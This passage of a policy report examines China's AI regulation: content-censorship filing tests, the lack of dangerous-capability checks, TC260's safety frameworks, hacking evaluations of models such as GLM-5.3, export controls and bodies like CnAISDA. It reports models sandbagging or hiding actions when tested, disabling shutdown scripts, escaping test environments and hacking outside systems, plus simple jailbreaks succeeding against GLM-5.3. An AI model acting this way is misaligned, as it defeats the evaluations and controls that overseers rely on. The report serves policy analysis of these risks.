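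The filing tests are perhaps the best clue to what filing added. Under the older platform rules, a company could mostly stay out of trouble by deleting and blocking content. The filing standard scores a model's answers before any filter changes them, and a model fails if it refuses more than 5% of a set of questions mostly about China. If companies train for these tests, control should move from filters into the model's weights, and models should give approved answers instead of refusing. There are signs of both changes. Naseh and colleagues believed R1 was the first model with this kind of censorship in its downloadable version, and by late 2026 most of the recent Chinese models that Ozerov tested were endorsing official positions instead of refusing.

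This evidence is suggestive at best. Users dislike refusals, so companies had a commercial reason to reduce them, apart from the rules. DeepSeek still refuses often, although it is under the same standard as other companies. It released V3 and R1 only a month apart, and the rules can't have changed enough in that time to explain the difference between the two models. The wide variation between Chinese services suggests that the state sets the goal and leaves companies a good deal of freedom in how to reach it.

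The evidence that would settle the question exists but is not public. Companies have the versions of their models from before the first submission, and officials test these before asking for changes. Researchers could measure the filing's effect almost directly by asking a model the same questions before its first review and after its acceptance. Until then, the most likely explanation is that China's content rules as a whole cause most of the refusals, and that the filing mainly made companies build compliance into the model and check it before launch.

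### The official case for control, and the main objection

The stated purposes of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organizations. On this view, a chatbot is another information service, and content that is unlawful to publish should not become lawful because a machine wrote it. The banned content includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other countries also restrict. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it gave the usual official position that the government manages the internet according to law, to create a clean space and protect people's information security and cultural rights. The answer left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

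The main objection is that these controls keep accurate information from people who ask for it. A ban on harming the nation's image makes no exception for true statements, so a correct answer about a massacre or an imprisoned dissident can be unlawful. The Measures also require providers to improve the accuracy of their services' output, and a model that describes Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist conflicts with that requirement. Officials could reply that they never asked for invented facts. That may be true, but a company has few honest options when it must avoid the correct answer and is limited in how often it can refuse.

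Pan and Xu argue that the harm falls mostly on people who know little about the subject. Someone who already knows what happened in 1989 will recognize an evasion, but a student who doesn't may take a smooth, incomplete answer for the whole story. A blocked website or a refusal at least shows that something is missing. If Chinese models keep moving from refusals to approved answers, users will find the control harder to notice even if it becomes no stricter.

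The state may also lose useful information. Research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism online and concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together, partly because the leadership learns about corrupt officials and failing policies from complaints. Chinese models are less selective and also refuse a large share of criticism that doesn't call on anyone to act. Liu and colleagues point out that the government then restricts criticism without getting the information that tolerating it used to provide.

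## Does the regime look for dangerous capabilities?

No binding Chinese rule requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, whether in biology, hacking or escape from human control. The Interim Measures mention none of these, and the 2025 safety standard includes no tests for them. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, also reported in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that developers of advanced models face no such mandatory check.

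The rules on AI agents come closest to looking for dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers in joint guidelines to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. But a duty to improve doesn't specify a level developers must reach, and the newspaper mentions no test that an agent must pass before launch. The mandatory agent standard, in drafting since July, could eventually include one.

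Officials could also ask for more than the written rules require. They choose their own questions for the test accounts, so some officials may have asked about pathogens or malware, but no public description of the filing process mentions such a test.

### Three editions of the safety framework

Chinese officials and experts do discuss these dangers at length in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee has published an edition every September since 2024.

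In the first edition of its framework, TC260 described loss of control as a distant possibility. It wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. AI Safety in China called the framework the country's first of its kind and considered its treatment of frontier risks substantial.

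The 2025 edition went further on weapons and open-weight models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also warned that flaws in an open model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. For open models, it proposed only that developers assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly.

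By September 2026 TC260 was describing events that had reportedly happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers three of them in some detail:

- **Recursive self-improvement**, in which AI helps to build better AI. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development in this way, and that people may lose the ability to foresee or control where it goes.
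- **Deception of evaluators.** Some models, on noticing that they were in a test, deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done in order to get a better result. Others altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down.
- **Escape from test environments.** Models trying to raise their scores exploited flaws in the environment, broke out of isolation and hacked real systems outside.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models. It concludes that such behavior makes safety evaluations less reliable. This matters for the filing system because officials type questions into a test account and read the answers. A model that detects the test can give the answers officials want, and neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard includes a check for this.

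The framework is not binding because it is guidance from a technical committee. It ranks below a departmental rule and isn't even a recommended standard, which would list items an assessor could mark as compliant or not. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 edition to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. According to SecurityLab, the 2026 edition also sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. In its opening principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), with safety alongside it.

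Guidance can become binding, and Sheehan and Singer expected this to happen much faster in China than in the United States. They had some grounds for this, since TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework four months after its first edition, and the standards on labeling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly editions as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law.

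The 2025 standard, however, dropped the 2024 document's passage on the most serious risks, while TC260 was writing more and more about them in its framework. Its drafters may have thought the framework was a better place for the passage. Companies now read about these risks in the framework, but nobody checks whether they follow it.

### What developers publish

Developers have no legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and they publish very little about any testing they do. *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (2026), by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It looked for published results on harmful answers, resistance to misuse, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and counted only results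 that could be matched to a specific model.

The researchers found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Nine of these, about 1% of all releases, had results at or before launch. Another 16 got them later, a median of 42 days after launch and in one case 349 days after. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Only three documents covered hacking or biological capabilities, according to SecurityLab.

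These figures count only published test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) points out that companies may have run tests privately. In many cases they certainly did, since every company that files a model has to test it against the 31 risks, but the CAC keeps those results secret. The total also includes small and old models that nobody would suspect of helping to build a weapon. More worryingly, the researchers found no published results for 93% of releases of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and tend to be newer and more capable.

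SemiAnalysis's count shows that, after three years of compulsory filing, Chinese companies still don't routinely report publicly on the safety of their models. The review covered only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much worse they are than Western ones.

### What outside testers found

Foreign institutes have done some of the testing that Chinese law does not require. They can do it without permission because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The American institute CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the name the Beijing company Zhipu AI uses abroad.

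CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Each attack can reach up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the share of milestones reached across all the flaws.

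The table also includes results for two later Chinese models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The score for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the company's own (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*).

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score | Tester |
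|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 32.2% | CAISI and the UK institute |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | CAISI |

Testers set up their runs differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. The American models in the table were also no longer the strongest by July, when the leading ones averaged 76.2%, according to Shen.

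CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar result on narrow hacking tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was probably somewhat weaker. CAISI estimated that it would solve 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help, with mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning crime. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The graders did not check whether the biology answers were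 accurate, so this result does not show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a pathogen. Z.ai itself had reported no results for hacking, security against hijacking or safeguards.

Most of the evidence on loss of control is recent. In October 2026, a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August. TC260's September 2026 framework also describes models disabling shutdowns and escaping test environments.

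Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tracks such risks on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on July 19, then reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes to the platform. Concordia's work and the DeepSeek tests show that people in China know how to run evaluations of this kind, but the filing system doesn't require them.

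### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, without releasing the weights. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would withhold them for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of August, it released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and alter the model.

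Z.ai writes on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from later training, during which hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A regulator who had cleared GLM-5.2 would therefore have learned little about GLM-5.3, but the filing rules don't clearly require a new review when a company retrains a model.

No published account shows a regulator taking part in the delay. ChinaTechNews lists the testing partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners and mentions no official body. Z.ai may have talked to the authorities privately, and it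 would be a little surprising if a listed company with such a model had not. But as far as is known, the company itself decided to delay the release, for how long, and who would test the model.

In July, the newsletter ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had sketched how Beijing might handle a Chinese model with strong hacking skills. The possibilities included a release with minimal intervention and a staged release that gave access first to ministries and then to trusted companies. GLM-5.3 had a staged release, but it was short and the company appears to have run it itself. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

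The two weeks gave the security partners some time, though not much, to fix more than 2,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training, but can run the model without the screening and monitoring, which are part of the hosted service.

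The trained refusals were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against the protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they are not neutral judges. They also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from a model like this.

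Anthropic's researchers built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts with GLM-5.3 and in 56 of 410 with Mythos Preview, a gap too small to separate the two models. Testers with no product to sell largely agree with them about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier and ahead of every other open-weight model it had evaluated (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous model (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*,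 2026).

At least three foreign bodies published assessments of this model's hacking ability within ten weeks of the release of its weights, but no Chinese authority has said that it made one.

### Internal models and open weights

Even if the CAC added a good hacking test to the filing tomorrow, two kinds of model would largely escape it.

A model that a company uses only internally is exempt from filing. Yet several of the incidents in TC260's latest framework happened during testing, which normally comes before any launch. A model can break out of a test environment and attack a real network months before its developer has anything to file. Z.ai learned about GLM-5.3's hacking skills during training, and the filing rules did not require it to tell anyone. SecurityLab says that Chinese regulation mostly covers applications, content and the behavior of agents, and does not cover the training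 of advanced models.

Open weights may also fall outside the regime, because Article 17 applies to services and a company that uploads a file of weights is not obviously providing one. If another firm builds a public chatbot on those weights, that firm has to file or register, and officials can test its chatbot. But a criminal who runs the same weights on a private server offers no service and files nothing. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether, so CAISI describes its safeguard results, which came from testing with prompts alone, as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

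TC260 acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. The authorities have reason to tolerate the risk of open models, since openness has helped defenders. When OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times.

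Open weights do little to weaken political content control, because few people in China will download a 320-billion-parameter model to ask about censored topics such as Tiananmen. They matter more for hacking and biology, where a handful of capable users can do serious harm and are also the people most likely to run a model themselves.

### The proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed the first measure in this area that could bind companies. They opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry cited safety, saying such tools could help attackers hit critical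 infrastructure. It also called the review routine.

The exemptions cover most of the ways a Chinese model reaches foreign users. According to EconoTimes, the controls would not apply to technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, or to foreigners who use a model remotely through an app, a website or a programming interface. They would apply when a company sends a restricted technology abroad for a customer to run locally.

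GLM-5.3's weights were already public by October, so the controls would not apply to them. It is less clear how the ministries would treat the first release of a new model's weights. If publication counts as an export, a company might need permission to release a model trained to find vulnerabilities. If it doesn't, the company could avoid the controls by publishing the model instead of selling it. Concordia AI's newsletter said in a headline that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

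The proposal also contains no safety test. It would regulate who abroad may receive a technology, but the export catalogue would not stop a Chinese company from building a malware generator and using it at home. The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries have not published a final version. In the meantime, companies have to register certain exports in advance.

### Could content testing prepare China for graver risks?

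Some observers think the current system, though focused on speech, is building what China would need to govern more dangerous models. Bit Wise made a version of this argument in 2024. Sheehan and Singer further support it, since they believe China's AI policy community is betting on technical standards and model evaluations as a light, flexible way to manage serious risks.

China's existing regime could plausibly be extended to cover dangerous capabilities. The CAC already has access to models before launch and can keep them offline, a power that most governments lack. TC260's proposal to keep weapons knowledge out of training data would require much the same sampling and filtering that companies already do, with a different list of forbidden subjects. Developers also have plenty of practice training models to refuse topics. State-backed evaluators have begun to widen their testing too. According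 to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

But the skills transfer less well than the institutions. To find out whether a model can break into a browser, testers need a vulnerable browser, a safe place to attack it and people who understand the result. Filtering helps much less against hacking than against weapons knowledge, because a model that writes excellent software has already learned most of what it needs for hacking. Refusal training can produce a model that reacts more to the wording of a request than to its substance. GLM-5.2 refused requests that sounded criminal, then helped build attacks for as long as the testers allowed.

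The other difficulty is that dangerous capabilities are not a high priority. The same think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control over very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). In late 2025, Sheehan and Singer still judged that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

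The argument is therefore plausible about what the CAC could do, but it describes the CAC's record poorly. Adding a capability test to the filing would require a revised standard and some specialist testers. It would not require a new law, given how much officials already demand without one. The drafters of the mandatory agent standard have an early opportunity to add such a test. The text will show whether they test what an agent can do when it ignores its instructions or only check that the company has a procedure for that case.

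## What has the China AI Safety and Development Association done?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. So far it has mainly organized conferences and issued statements. There is no public record of it testing a model itself, and no known rule allows it to demand a model from a developer or to stop a launch. However, several of its member institutions test models, including for dangers that the filing system does not cover.

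### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted publicly on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the intergovernmental AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who advises the State Council, chaired the event. He called the new body China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in talks with institutes abroad, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2025).

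Eight institutions founded it:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT (in full, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), which evaluates AI models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development

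In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found the last of these the most surprising member because it had played only a small part in international debates on AI. It already coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, so it may be there to provide administrative support. It may also represent industry's interests alongside the safety researchers.

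Shortly before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that the group's website listed ten "experts" but no director. One of its leading figures is Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the group's main public advocate, although the website did not mention her.

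The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" describes it better than "association", since the members remain separate institutions with their own work. The English name also moves "safety" ahead of "development". Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way of stressing safety to foreigners and development at home.

### Staff, money and government backing

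In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and over 100 full-time staff. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), the same researchers reported no change, and CnAISDA's website still had no Chinese version. CnAISDA's account of an event it held in July 2026 names the hosts and speakers but does not mention staff or funding.

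Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this publicly that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He heads an innovation center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had already thought this agency might be the sponsor.

Huo's statement expressed government support for CnAISDA but gave it no legal power comparable to the CAC's power to keep a chatbot offline. CnAISDA can invite a company to share a model, as any university can.

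### Two years of conferences

At the launch in Paris, CnAISDA presented a document with six proposals for international cooperation. It called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and for safety institutes to share what they learn. It also called for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese version proposes only early warnings (预警). The difference is important because only a threshold would commit governments to defining a particular level of danger.

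CnAISDA's next major public activity was a three-hour session it organized at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the first plenary at the conference to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released a revised version of the safety pledges that Chinese companies had first signed in December 2024.

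China kept a lower profile at the next intergovernmental summit, in India in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller Chinese delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements.

On July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, again during the Shanghai conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of advanced models. Yao named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a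 model for grading an organization's safety capability.

The published account of the meeting reports no agreement, joint test or test result. This may be because the meeting was private, but CnAISDA's influence is hard to judge without such details. Member institutions did the technical work the account describes, and CnAISDA's visible contribution was to bring the researchers and foreign guests together.

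The table compares CnAISDA with the institutes it calls its counterparts.

| Function | British and American institutes | CnAISDA | Its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models for abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons | No tests of its own on record | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy test models |
| Research | Do their own, for example on how developers can show that a system is safe | No research team of its own as of 2025 | Publish benchmarks and technical papers |
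| Standards | CAISI is part of the US standards agency | Says it promotes safety standards; released the revised company pledges | Help draft national standards |
| Diplomacy | Work with institutes abroad | Its main function | Hold their own talks with foreign experts |

### Why a network?

During 2024 several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national safety institute. Organizations with similar names appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed a slide at the United Nations in September about a similar body.

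Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and Chinese documents, conclude that a network of existing organizations let the government avoid choosing one over the others. It also required no new agency and left the Communist Party free to decide later who should supervise advanced AI. China could follow the examples of Canada, France and India, which had also built their institutes from existing organizations.

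DigiChina pointed out that the network left out two candidates, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the similarly named Shanghai group. But Zeng, who directs the Beijing institute, is also one of CnAISDA's leaders.

Diplomacy probably mattered as well. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a Chinese body to contact. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organizations named on it. The listing makes technical cooperation with the academy riskier for Americans, though it does not forbid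 all contact.

### A voice abroad or influence at home?

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, and many observers expected a national institute that would test advanced models. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA, the body that emerged, as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. Singer and colleagues likewise thought the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

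They also thought the association could matter within China, because its leaders already advised the government and had gained standing from its successful launch. They cited an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, as evidence that the country's leaders were listening. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

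This is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence. According to Concordia AI, the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a founding member of the association. Zheng later warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, so these concerns can reach the leadership without going through CnAISDA.

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 Shanghai conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with the risks of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, much as he had the year before. The conference published an action plan that called for shared testing platforms and emergency measures but named no government body to carry them out. The result was disappointing for anyone hoping for new domestic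 rules.

Better evidence comes from March 2026, when the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its four vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. CnAISDA's website lists both among its leaders. They can now influence the standards that Chinese companies have to meet. But both came from major testing institutions and might well have got these posts without CnAISDA. CnAISDA therefore still looks mainly like a body for representing China abroad, made up of people who have influence at home for other reasons.

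### The companies' pledges

On December 24, 2024, 17 companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. The organizer was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarizes the six pledges. The companies promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
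- test their models rigorously, including with simulated attacks
- protect data better
- secure their software and hardware
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and for AI in physical machines such as robots

Nobody can enforce these promises, but CAICT followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025. It published brief summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to give much insight into any single company.

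The version released at CnAISDA's session in July 2025 broadened the sixth pledge to include preventing "frontier" risks, which it did not define, and assessing misuse in high-risk settings. It also added a seventh pledge, which committed companies to international dialogue. Accounts of who signed it differ. Concordia AI reported that five more companies, including ZTE and Vivo, had joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and some others were absent from the second round. The organizers may have kept the original signatories on the list whether or not they had endorsed the new text.

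The Chinese pledges resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have also signed the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text places more emphasis on thresholds, which are levels of risk, set by companies in advance, at which they must act. None of the six Chinese pledges requires a company to specify a test result that would stop a release. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

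In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments, on AI agents.

The state is involved even though participation is voluntary. The president of CAICT and a deputy director-general from the industry ministry attended the alliance's plenary that month, and a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). A company may hesitate to refuse a request from people so close to its regulators. But if DeepSeek did stay out of the second round, it could still remain on the market, which it could not do if it skipped the CAC's filing.

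### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT has tested Chinese models under its AI Safety Benchmark since April 2024. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks such as hidden instructions, and the safety of applications. On February 10, 2026, CAICT released version 2.0, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls the most comprehensive revision yet. It adds three areas:

- **frontier safety**, including a model's awareness of itself, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
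- **safety in particular settings**, such as energy, finance and transport
- **safety of new applications**, mainly agents and the platforms that run them

CAICT, a government think tank, now has a framework for several dangers that the 2025 safety standard omits, but it is less clear when it will run the tests. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new framework. CAICT's published results had also narrowed during 2025, when they covered only hallucinations and coding models.

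Companies choose whether to take part. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited them to register their models for the 2026 round, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Most of its earlier results are anonymous. In July 2025, for example, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

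Registration probably attracts companies that expect to do well, since a certificate is useful in marketing. A developer worried about its model's hacking skills has no reason to apply. More companies may take part if the results are anonymous, but customers then can't use the results to see which product to avoid.

### The Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing institute

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of China's most detailed published work on severe risks. In July 2025 it released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines that a model should never cross and earlier indicators that should prompt a warning. It covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems.

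The laboratory then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these limits, using software from the British institute. AI Frontiers called this an important step but said Chinese evaluation work was far less mature than American and British work. The framework is a guideline for developers, so the laboratory could report that a model had crossed a red line but could not make anyone withdraw it.

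The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does similar work for the capital, though less is known about it. Singer and colleagues say it appears to evaluate Chinese models. The institute has also published a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026.

Both can test open-weight models without asking permission, as foreign institutes do. But these tests happen too late to prevent a model's release, and the public learns nothing from them about stronger models that a company has kept private.

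### TC260's safety working group

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, known as WG9, on March 20, 2026. A group for emerging technologies, which also handled quantum computing, had done most of this work before. The other vice-chairs, besides Wei, come from the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state center for security evaluation. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize each other's test results.

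The committee's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were more conventional. They include agents, AI companions, data protection, safety guardrails, grading the security of applications and assessing how mature an organization's safety work is. None explicitly covers weapons, hacking ability or loss of control, although standards on agents or guardrails could address some of these. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, in which it identifies 11 threats. AI Safety in China describes the report as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, with some measures for intervening when an agent exceeds its limits.

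More than 350 people from over 200 organizations attended the group's meeting on May 12 and 13, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

### Authority in one place, expertise in another

The CAC can examine a chatbot before its public release and block it, but its tests mostly cover content. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory have methods for studying deception, hacking and loss of control, but they can't apply them to a model until a company registers or releases it. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview that China doesn't require regular adversarial testing of its most advanced models. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to the interview as quoted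 by ChinAI.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. It reports that regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and that leading developers treated it as compliance. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, but it was gaining attention in some of the safety institutions. If developers mostly do what the rules require, they are unlikely to do much about risks the rules don't cover.

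The regulators' priorities may be starting to change. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology. The warning would make it easier for the experts to propose a test for these risks, though it doesn't create one itself.

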